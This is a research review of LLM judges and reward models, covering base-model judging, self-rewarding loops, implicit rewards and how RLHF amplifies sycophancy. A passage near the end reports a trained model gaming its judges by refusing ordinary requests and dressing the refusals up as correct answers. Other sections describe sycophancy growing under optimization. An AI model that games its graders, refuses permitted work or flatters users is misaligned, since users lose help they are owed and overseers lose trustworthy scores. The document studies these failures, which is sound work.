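The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on its own labels and compared the result with the same model tuned on labels from other sources. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the mathematics task and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other two:

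| Source of the training labels | Is this math solution correct? | Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | Which response is better? (Alpaca) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's correct labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| One person per item | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| The base model, with ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

When asked directly, without examples, the base models scored about 48%, 60% and 50%, which is close to guessing. So Llama 70B improved from 50% to 68% at comparing responses, although nobody had told it which were better. This is probably the best evidence that much of the ability to judge is present before post-training. Labels with the same overall accuracy but random errors gave worse results, so tolerance of bad labels doesn't explain the improvement.

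ICM's small lead over human labels means less, because each human training label was one person's opinion, while the test labels were the majority vote of four people and therefore less noisy. Also, nobody outside Meta can check what was in Llama's pretraining data. If it included instruction data or ratings of answers, as some recent models' pretraining data does, ICM would draw on that as well as on ordinary text.

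Wen and colleagues also tried a version of ICM on a commercial model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Its base model labeled 5,000 pairs of outputs for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and the researchers trained a reward model on the labels. They trained a second reward model on Anthropic's high-quality human labels, then used each reward model to train an assistant. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one without human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding. A reward model for Claude 4 Opus, rather than human raters, scored the assistants.

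The reward models differed more. When each was trained on 5,000 pairs, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average on RewardBench, a test of reward models. On two difficult parts of the test, it reached 66%, while most of the reward models scored little better than chance. Good human labels evidently added something that ICM couldn't get from the base model.

### Is there a reward in the logits?

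ICM still requires prompting the model for a judgment. A more radical idea is that an answer's log-probability is already a judgment, so the model doesn't need to be asked. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that any model trained to predict the next token contains a reward model.

Their argument starts from the logits, the scores a model computes for each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Inverse reinforcement learning observes an expert's behavior and works out a reward that would explain it. In one version, the researcher looks for a score Q(s, a) for each token a in each context s, such that choosing tokens in proportion to exp(Q/α) makes the expert's text as likely as possible. Next-token prediction solves the same problem, so the logits of a trained model can serve as Q. The reward for a single token is then

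$$r(s_h, a_h) = \alpha \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1})$$

Here π is the model, s_h is the context before token a_h, and V(s) is the reward the model can expect from context s onward, which also comes from the logits. Adding up the tokens of an answer y cancels every V except the first, which depends only on the prompt x:

$$r(x, y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

For two answers to the same prompt, the difference in reward is α times the difference in log-probability. If α is 1 and the log-probabilities are −20 and −23, the rewards differ by 3, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the expert would prefer the first answer with a probability of about 0.95.

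The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on Li and colleagues' assumption that the training text comes from an expert who writes nearly as well as possible by the standard in question. That is plausible for carefully chosen demonstrations but much less so for web text. After the request to explain the moon landing, GPT-3 gave a high probability to more requests of the same kind, which would count as good answers by this measure.

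Li and colleagues also prove that the predicted preference differs from the expert's by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in log-probability for any token in any context. With α at 1 and answers of 500 tokens, guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 requires ε to be below 0.0004. A real model is unlikely to be that accurate in every context. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of reward design, points out that the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length, so most never occur in training.

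Li and colleagues report that their reward beat LLM judges and could beat reward models trained on human labels. But their base models include some that have had supervised fine-tuning, and success with one of those wouldn't show that the reward came from pretraining.

Training a model on its own log-probabilities has an odd consequence. The formula for the best model in RLHF multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β). If r is the answer's log-probability under the reference model, the result is

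$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.5, two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 end up at about 0.77 and 0.23. The more likely answer always gains probability. This helps when a model's most likely answer is usually right, as it may be in mathematics, but it can't correct a model that prefers a wrong answer.

In writing, training on an endogenous reward makes text blander. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) call this "triviality bias" in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, always choosing the most likely token earns the highest reward. For example, if the reward is the natural log of a token's probability and three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, always choosing the first earns an average of −0.92, while sampling in the original proportions earns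 −1.08.

In their experiments, the reward helped one model and hurt another. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant further on good writing, then trained it with its own log-probabilities as the reward, and its score on a long-form writing test rose from 83.1 to 84.5. On a different model that already specialized in writing, the same reward lowered the score for literature and arts from 70.6 to 69.6. Their correction adds a bonus for tokens that became more likely during the tuning on good writing, and shrinks the bonus for tokens that are already very likely. With this correction, the two scores rose to 86.3 and 74.2. LLM judges did the scoring here too.

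*Beyond Imitation* (2025) takes a similar approach, measuring a tuned model's log-probabilities relative to an earlier checkpoint, and reports consistent gains over supervised training. Both corrections resemble the score that DPO computes from a trained model and its reference model. Because they measure what tuning changed, they are weak evidence that the base model alone contains a good reward.

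### Rubrics and scrambled text

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) thought open models were difficult to use as evaluators without further tuning because the models had not been designed for that role, so in *PandaLM* they tuned LLaMA to judge responses.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) supports this view for detailed scoring. The study had base and instruction-tuned versions of two models score texts on 24 criteria for each of three tasks. The tasks were to predict which research papers a conference had accepted, which public comments on proposed US regulations had received a response, and which stories Reddit users had upvoted.

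They first checked that each judge could tell real texts from word salad. They mixed 30 real texts with 30 made by shuffling words, and calculated how often a real text scored higher than a scrambled one. A judge that guessed would get 0.5, and the researchers required 0.80:

| Judge | How researchers read the score | Papers | Comments | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Written number | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
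| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Written number | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | Token probabilities | 0.999 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The Gemma base model failed all three tasks, and the tuned version passed them all. The Llama base model passed two, but it only gave scores of 0 and 10. The tuned Llama wasn't much more discriminating, giving the same score in 95% of its story ratings.

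Spangher and colleagues conclude that base models of this size can't judge with a rubric. They warn against treating the gap between a base model and its tuned version as a measure of what post-training teaches about research papers or fiction. Post-training may have added knowledge of the field, but it also made the model able to do the task. The gap reflects both effects, and the researchers see no way to separate them at this model size.

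They tried to make the comparison fairer by rewriting the instructions separately for each judge. A small predictor then learned to forecast the real outcomes from the 24 scores. Its accuracy, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, was 0.06 to 0.10 higher with scores from the tuned Gemma than from the base model. For Llama, the gain was 0.06 on papers, 0.05 on comments and zero on stories. Because the predictor learns how to weigh each criterion from real outcomes, it can use information even in scores that would be poor verdicts by themselves.

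### A creativity test that only base models passed

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) also used scrambled text but got nearly the opposite result. It followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. OLMo 2 also had a final RLVR stage. Zephyr starts from the base version of Mistral 7B.

Each judge saw two stories and an unfinished sentence, "The more creative response is Response". The researchers compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token and averaged over both orders. In a second version, they replaced "creative" with "better". Before measuring anyone's taste, they checked how often each judge preferred a story to its own words in random order, with 60 pairs per judge:

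| Family and question | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, which is "more creative" | 95% | 47% | 47% | 48% |
| OLMo 2, which is "better" | 100% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Zephyr, which is "more creative" | 88% | 13% | 40% | – |
| Zephyr, which is "better" | 97% | 88% | 98% | – |

Both base models passed with either word, and every post-trained model failed with "creative". Most of the failing judges usually answered "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's SFT model instead chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. It gave the two answer letters 99% of its next-token probability, so it was clearly answering the question. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", which would explain why it chose the scrambled text.

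The researchers repeated the test on the two SFT models with their chat templates, and both still failed with "creative" and passed with "better", so the prompt format didn't cause the difference. A coding error had produced the phrase "The more better response", but the SFT models also passed when the grammar was corrected.

This is an easy test for a judge. None of the models, base or tuned, reliably noticed when a good story answered a different prompt. When asked which story was better, they chose correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. The check shows that these base models can recognize a coherent story, but it provides little evidence about whether they could rank two competent ones.

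### How the question and the readout change the result

The studies seem to disagree about whether base models can judge, but they asked for different things:

| Study | What the base model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Pick a lettered option, with probabilities read directly | Approached a preference model trained on human choices |
| Wen and colleagues | Call a comparison true or false, without examples | About 50% correct |
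| Wen and colleagues | The same, after training on its own ICM labels | 68% correct |
| Spangher and colleagues, Llama | Write a score for each criterion | Wrote only 0 or 10 |
| Spangher and colleagues, Gemma | Score each criterion, with probabilities read directly | Failed to spot scrambled text |
| Nik Khah and Bahreini | Complete a sentence with "A" or "B" | Spotted scrambled text 97% to 100% of the time when asked which was "better" |

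Writing a verdict in free text is the hardest format for a base model. Reading log-probabilities avoids this step, but the Gemma result shows that this isn't enough by itself. A rubric with a numerical scale is probably harder for a base model to interpret than an unfinished sentence comparing two stories. Examples in the prompt can help. Wen and colleagues found that without labeled examples the model had too little context to understand the task, while eight were often enough to start the search, even with random labels.

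None of these studies varied the question, the examples and the readout separately on one pair of models. Spangher and colleagues' results for Llama come closest, because they include both written scores and token probabilities under the same instructions. On regulatory comments, the tuned model's advantage in forecasting outcomes fell from 0.13 with written scores to 0.07 with token probabilities. On papers, it rose from 0.06 to 0.08. On stories, changing the readout improved both models by about 0.05, while tuning made hardly any difference.

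Whether the base or chat version of a model judges better can depend on how its judgments are elicited. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four open models on everyday moral judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. The chat versions beat the base versions when both were asked directly, by about 8 percentage points for the Llama models. With ICM, all four base versions scored at least 81% and beat the chat versions, even when the chat versions had many labeled examples in the prompt.

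That comparison favors ICM in one respect, since ICM can revise its labels for about 2,000 items until they fit together, while the chat models answered each question once. A chat model may still be better for judging items one at a time. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training supplies most of the ability to judge. The gains also varied a lot by type of question. ICM raised the Mistral base model's score from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which outcome is more pleasant.

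### Taste and the standards people want

A judge may recognize a coherent story and still have preferences that people don't share. Nik Khah and Bahreini mainly asked whether post-training makes judges prefer predictable writing. Post-training is known to make models write more predictably. If it also made judges prefer such writing, they would not reward a model for learning to write more originally.

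Each checkpoint wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, and another model scored how surprising each story was. The score is the average negative log-probability of the story's tokens, so a low score means predictable text. When scored by the other family's base model, stories from OLMo 2's post-trained checkpoints were 7% to 9% less surprising than those from the OLMo 2 base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%, and nearly all of it came with SFT.

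The judges changed much less. Each compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family, and the researchers estimated how much predictability affected the choice between two stories of equal length. In the average pair, being more predictable raised a story's chance of being chosen as better by about 2.3 percentage points with the OLMo 2 base model and about 2.8 points with the fully trained model. Zephyr leaned slightly toward less predictable stories, and more so after DPO.

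Ten prompts are too few to rule out a somewhat larger change, up to 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most. The direction is also uncertain, because the two stories in each pair came from different training stages. A judge's apparent preference for unpredictable writing may be a preference for something else about the stories from one stage.

The researchers tried to fix this by pairing stories by the same writer that differed only in predictability. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Raising the temperature did, but within a few lines one story described a river as missing, nonexistent for centuries and erased. The researchers also tried choosing the least predictable of Zephyr's ordinary stories, but some of those made no sense. In a blind reading of eight pairs, the two researchers preferred the more predictable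 story six times. They never ran the judges on these pairs, since a judge might have preferred the predictable stories because they were better.

Post-training did change other judging habits. When asked for the more creative story, judges in both families favored longer stories more strongly by the end of training, and their answers depended more on the order of the stories. When asked for the better story, Zephyr again came to favor longer ones, but OLMo 2 moved toward shorter ones. The effect of training on length preference therefore depends on the model family and on whether the question says "better" or "more creative." These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and larger judges may behave differently.

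Even when a base model judges well, its standard comes from its training text and may differ from what the user wants. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's standard for a good poem doesn't involve the sun. Making the model's labels consistent with each other could not reveal a preference that only the researchers knew.

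Human labels can teach a judge such a standard, but only as well as the people agree on it. PandaLM's developers collected about 2,500 human-labeled comparisons for their test set and kept about 1,000, removing those on which the annotators disagreed too much. On Alpaca, training on GPT-4o's labels worked no better than training on labels from one person per item. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train commercial models may limit how well those models judge helpfulness and harmlessness. Constitutional AI avoids some of these problems by writing the standard into the prompt, where people can read and change it. When the assistant trained this way became too accusatory, the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage such responses, and its behavior seemed to improve.

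## Training models specifically to judge

Most chat models learn to judge only as a by-product of learning to answer requests. Developers can also train a model directly to judge, using examples of answers and the verdicts they should get. This can substantially improve the judge's agreement with people, but a judge that closely matches the reference verdicts it is tested against may still fail when developers use its verdicts to train another model.

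### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured how much judge training improved the base model Llama 2 70B's agreement with human rankings. When they tuned it on 3,200 highly ranked instruction examples from Open Assistant, it agreed with the human rankings on 65.1% of pairs of answers. When they instead tuned the base model on the same examples plus 1,630 examples of judging, agreement was 78.7%.

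Open Assistant contains people's rankings of answers but no written verdicts, so the researchers had the instruction-tuned model write a short justification and a score out of 5 for each answer. They kept the verdicts whose scores matched the human order as training examples, but threw out some of the verdicts that gave a 4 because the model gave that score so often. The test rankings came from the same dataset, so the 13.6-point gain may not carry over fully to other kinds of answers or other raters.

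The researchers then let the model produce its own preference data:

1. A model writes new instructions in the style of Open Assistant. To save time, the finished assistant Llama 2 Chat 70B did this step in both rounds.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each instruction.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, and the software averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
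5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

| Training data | Pairs ranked as people ranked them | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 instruction examples | 65.1% | 0.253 |
| The same, plus 1,630 judging examples | 78.7% | 0.279 |
| The same, plus 3,964 self-scored pairs | 80.4% | 0.331 |
| The same, plus 6,942 more self-scored pairs | 81.7% | 0.349 |

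Which step helped most depends on the measure. The judging examples clearly improved agreement on pairs the most, but the two rounds of self-training together improved rank correlation more than twice as much as the judging examples did. The test set is also small, with about 190 instructions and nearly three ranked answers for each. That makes roughly 500 pairs, so each round of self-training produced a net gain of fewer than a dozen correctly judged pairs.

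The wording of the judging prompt made a bigger difference than this training. Under the researchers' prompt, the model adds one point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and clarity. Under an earlier prompt, it chose one of five described levels of quality. With that earlier prompt, the first model agreed with people only 26.6% of the time, and its scores had a slight negative correlation with the human rankings. Yuan and colleagues think the model had trouble breaking a single choice into smaller questions. The 65.1% figure is therefore a poor measure of what instruction tuning alone contributes to judging, since another reasonable prompt gives a much lower number.

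### Does following instructions better make a better judge?

The model became better at judging even though the self-scored pairs contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model became better at following instructions in general, and judging is a form of instruction following.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Each pair also reflects the model's own verdict, so DPO may have directly strengthened the model's standard for good answers. A fairer test would compare this model with a second copy trained on pairs scored by another judge, which the study didn't do. Judging can also improve without instruction following improving. Adding the judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, but GPT-4 preferred the model with those examples in 30.5% of comparisons and the model without them in 30.9%.

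It's unclear how much instruction following improved in the later rounds. GPT-4 preferred the second-round model's answers in 47.7% of comparisons and the first-round model's in 12.5%, but by then the average answer was 2.3 times as long as before self-training, and GPT-4 may have favored the longer answers. The researchers saw the same trend when they compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model wrote them, but people can favor long answers too. Over the two rounds, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. None of this affects the 81.7%, which measures agreement with people, not with GPT-4.

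Another experiment left out the judging examples. Without them, the model often broke the required format or gave nearly everything a score of 4, and the first round produced only 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964. Its answers still improved, but much less. So part of the benefit of the judging examples was that they taught the model to return usable scores that differed from one another.

### Why self-training levels off

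In the self-rewarding loop, DPO trains only the model's answers, not its judgments. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a step in which the model judges its own judgments. The researchers started with the assistant Llama 3 8B Instruct and tuned it on the same kind of judging examples. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to every instruction and scored each answer 11 times. It then compared its judgments of the answer whose scores varied most, two at a time, and picked the more accurate one from each pair. In the first two rounds, DPO trained the model on these choices as well as on the pairs of answers.

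They also kept answers from growing longer by treating the top-scoring answers as equally good and preferring the shortest. For example, if the scores for one instruction run from 3 to 5, the preferred answer under a typical setting is the shortest one scoring at least 4.2, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring 3.8 or less.

After four rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%. The evidence that the model's judging improved is weaker. On 170 pairs for which GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict, the original assistant agreed with it 56.0% of the time and the final model 57.4%, a difference of two or three pairs. Tuning on the judging examples had lowered agreement to 51.5%. An assistant that has already gone through full post-training may have less to gain from such examples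 than a base model, though this test differs too much from the one for Llama 2 to settle the question.

The loop also made the model a more biased judge. When comparing two of its own judgments, the model initially chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time. After one round, it did so 98% of the time. Training on those choices raised the average score from about 4.1 to over 4.7 in two rounds, and a judge that scores almost every answer close to 5 can hardly rank them. When two judgments had the same score, the model increasingly picked whichever came first (88% of the time, up from 48%). Nothing in the loop could correct these biases, because the same model wrote the answers, judged them and evaluated its own judgments. The judge also improved little at scoring answers written by other models.

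### Scores, letters and reasons

A trained judge can be a scalar reward model, which computes a single score from an answer's hidden state, or the implicit reward that DPO derives from log-probabilities. It can also be a generative model that writes its verdict, either as a single letter or with a long explanation.

In *GRAM* (2025), Wang, Gan and colleagues trained scalar and generative judges on the same comparisons. The scalar judge was more accurate on new examples from the same dataset, but the generative one was more accurate on a different benchmark, RewardBench. The researchers suspect that a scalar model overfits more easily because it maps an answer straight to a number. They call the comparison preliminary.

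Their own judge, GRAM, produces only a letter. Before it trains on any preferences, it learns to write two different answers to each request, which needs no human labels. During preference training, the target probability for the correct letter is 0.9 instead of 1. If d is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect letter, and ε is 0.1, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(d) + \varepsilon d$$

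The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which always falls as d grows. With the second term added, the loss is lowest at d = log 9, or about 2.2, so training stops rewarding extra confidence once the model gives the correct letter a probability of 90%. GRAM, when trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 11.0 points higher on RewardBench than an ordinary scalar model and 5.1 points higher than an ordinary generative one.

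### Why implicit rewards generalize worse

An implicit reward seems to come free with every DPO-trained model, but several studies had found it less accurate than a scalar reward on new data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six assistants, with the same data and the same loss. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The average accuracies were:

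| Training data | Test data | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

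The implicit reward loses the most accuracy when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained scalar and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. When they reworded the answers, the scalar models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked nearly all of them backwards, with an accuracy of about 2%.

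To see why, suppose the hidden states stay fixed and the model takes one training step on a preferred answer and a rejected one. The scalar reward of some new answer then changes in proportion to

$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{w} - h_{l})$$

where the h's are the hidden states for the new, the preferred and the rejected answer. If these are (0.9, 0.2), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the product is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the new answer's reward goes up. Hidden states reflect meaning to a large degree. An answer that means the same as the preferred one therefore gains, even if it has no words in common with it.

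The implicit reward depends on the specific tokens in an answer. If the preferred answer is "Yes", training makes "Yes" more likely and synonyms such as "Sure" less likely, as in instruction tuning, so the reward for "Sure" falls. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and fixed hidden states, the implicit reward can never do better than guessing on tokens missing from its training data.

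They also tested a rival explanation, that a DPO-trained model has the harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They used the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, where writing an answer is much harder than checking one. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the scalar model's 98.0%, yet the model couldn't produce a single correct route. Mathematically, separating right from wrong answers by a margin of δ need not raise the total probability of right answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ/β at 5, right answers that together had a one-in-a-million chance before training could still have only about a 1 in 6,700 chance afterward.

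This account doesn't explain why implicit rewards did better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, and the researchers leave that question open. They also tested a third kind of judge, which is asked whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. It behaved like the scalar models. The weakness of implicit rewards is therefore no reason to expect a DPO-trained chat model to have the same weakness when asked directly for a verdict.

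### Written principles and repeated judgments

Some generative judges write out a standard before they apply it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built such a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, from Gemma 2 27B. Given a request and any number of answers, it writes principles suited to that request, then a critique of the answers, and finally a score from 1 to 10 for each.

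Good principles help a model judge more accurately. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the untrained Gemma assistant was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o that had already led to correct verdicts. The researchers needed the correct answers to select the GPT-4o principles, so the 68.0% result doesn't show that a model can find such principles without those answers.

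The training is meant to teach the model to find them. It starts with supervised training on judgments that picked the right answer. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of 1 when the best answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. The principles and critiques get no direct reward.

Because the judge writes different principles each time, repeating the judgment can add information. The software adds up the scores from 32 runs, so an answer's total can be anything from 32 to 320, and ties become rare. A separate scalar model can also rate the judgments and keep the better half. These are the average scores on four benchmarks for judges built from the same Gemma model:

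| Judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments added up | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 judgments | 72.8 |

GPT-4o scored 71.3 without this specialized training, so the training made a much smaller model perform about as well as a strong general one. The averages don't show the large differences on individual benchmarks. The scalar model was better at identifying correct answers to checkable questions (66.7 against 59.8 for a single DeepSeek-GRM judgment) but far worse on another benchmark, RMB (57.9 against 69.0).

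Judging examples appear to work best when mixed with general instruction data. The supervised stage used both, and when the researchers left out the general data, the average score after that stage fell from 68.8 to 63.3. No other omission they tested lowered the score as much. Leaving out the written principles lowered the final model's score by only 2.4 points.

### When another model trains on the verdicts

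These studies mostly measure how often a judge agrees with a fixed set of labels. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also tested what happens when a judge supplies the reward for training another model. They treated OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and had it score answers from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters then learned to reproduce its scores. Some of these models gave a score immediately, while others were trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

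Fine-tuning greatly increased agreement. Qwen3 14B's score without reasoning rose from 41.7 to 87.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Before fine-tuning, nearly all the models judged better when they reasoned, but afterwards reasoning made little difference.

The researchers then used the judges to train Llama 3.1 8B and two other assistants with reinforcement learning. Every judge ended up giving the model it trained almost the highest possible score. The gold-standard judge, which played no part in this training, often disagreed:

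| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the gold standard | The trained models' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 85.9 | Kept rising |
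| Qwen3 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard was a poor guide to how good the models trained against it would be. The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold standard equally well, but only one of them produced models that the gold standard rated highly. Models trained against the non-reasoning judges had learned to exploit flaws in those judges, which researchers call reward hacking. Using a larger judge delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it, and adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model didn't help.

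The length of the reasoning also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43 tokens before its score reached an agreement of 79.9, and the models trained with it soon learned to exploit it. With about 200 tokens, agreement was 86.0 and the trained models were better. The judge in the last row wrote almost 1,000 tokens.

The results so far favor reasoning judges, but when the researchers read Llama 3.1 8B's answers, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and to surround the refusal with text that made it look correct. It did this in all 100 cases they inspected. The gold-standard judge gave such answers top marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this model to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing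 part of the Arena-Hard benchmark.

The judges that had learned the gold standard's reasoning apparently copied it well enough to share its weaknesses, so both gave undeserved high scores to the same answers. Judges that compared answers in pairs led to the same kind of result. Anyone who didn't read the answers would have mistaken a rising gold-standard score for success, because the gold standard was itself a language model.

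### Inside a trained judge

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) looked for the changes that judge training makes inside a model. They compared Llama 3 8B with Themis, a judge that other researchers had tuned from it. Both models rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. GPT-4o had made a second copy of each summary with one error in it, such as a wrong name or number or a misspelling.

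To find the parts of the model that matter, the researchers ran it on the faulty summary and replaced one component's output with its output for the clean summary. The effect of that component is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{faulty}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{faulty}}}$$

where X measures the model's rating. If X is 4 for the clean summary, 3 for the faulty one and 3.5 after the replacement, the effect is 0.5.

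In Themis, early layers register the error at the word where it occurs. Attention heads around layers 13 to 15 of 32 carry this information to the end of the prompt, and later layers turn it into a rating. The researchers applied the model's final readout to each layer in turn and found that the rating appears quite suddenly at layer 26.

The untuned Llama 3 8B works in much the same way. It moves the information at the same depth, and its later layers contribute about as much to the rating (an average effect of 0.131, against 0.125 in Themis). Vasava and Jiang found two main differences. In the base model's early layers, the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, have an effect of 0.056 at the end of the prompt, compared with only 0.010 in Themis. The base model's rating also appears two layers later, at layer 28. These results fit the earlier finding that instruction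 tuning mostly adjusts attention heads that already exist.

However, a single error changed the base model's rating in only about 39% of pairs, a far lower share than for Themis. The tracing covers only pairs in which the rating changed, so it shows that the base model resembles Themis when it responds to an error, but can't explain why it so often doesn't respond. The comparison also lacks an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, so we can't tell whether the two differences come from training on judgments in particular or would appear after any instruction tuning.

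## Biases that judges acquire from their training

Training can give a judge preferences that have little to do with how good an answer is. Chat models tend to agree with the user, and many favor long or heavily formatted answers, answers they wrote themselves, or certain values. These biases come from different parts of training, and researchers understand some much better than others.

### How optimization increases agreement

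Preference training can make a model much more sycophantic even when raters only slightly favor agreeable answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens. It starts from the formula for the model that is optimal under the RLHF objective, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β) and divides by Z, the sum of these products over all answers.

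Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 for answers that agree with it and 0 for answers that correct it. The trained model's average of A is the reference model's average of A × exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the reference model's own average of A gives the change in agreement:

$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1) - P_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

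Z is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when A and exp(r/β) have a positive covariance under the reference model. In other words, it rises when agreeing answers tend to earn more. (Shapira and colleagues multiply the reward by β instead of dividing, so their β is the inverse of this one.)

Suppose half of the reference model's answers agree with the user and have a reward of 0.6, and the other half correct the user and have a reward of 0.4. With β at 1, the weights are 0.5 × e^0.6, or about 0.911, and 0.5 × e^0.4, or about 0.746. Agreeing answers get 0.911 of a total of 1.657, so agreement rises from 50% to about 55%. The covariance between agreement and e^reward is about 0.083, and dividing it by 1.657 gives the same increase of about 5 percentage points.

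Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model learns a reward gap of 0.2 when raters choose the agreeing answer only 55% of the time. If the reference model agrees with the user half the time, the trained model will agree 55% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 0.1. The same gap at β = 1 would raise agreement only to 2.4% if the reference model started at 2%.

Average rewards can be misleading when optimization is strong. Suppose all correcting answers have a reward of 0.5, and agreeing answers have a reward of 0.4 except for one in twenty, which gets 1.4. The agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.45, and at β = 1 agreement falls from 50% to 49.6%. At β = 0.1, the few high-reward answers get most of the weight, and agreement rises to 99.8%.

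The researchers tested how often public reward models favor agreement, using factual questions with a false hint from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" A model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and the reward models scored them. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so the reward models favored correction on most prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, increasing the number of answers made agreement more common on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average and rarer on the rest. The overall effect of optimization therefore depends on which prompts users send.

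Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. In the first example, a penalty of 0.2 would make the rewards equal and keep agreement at 50%. They prove that the right penalty prevents any rise in agreement while changing the ordinary RLHF result as little as possible. They haven't trained a model this way. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which a model could learn to evade.

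### Where sycophancy appears in training

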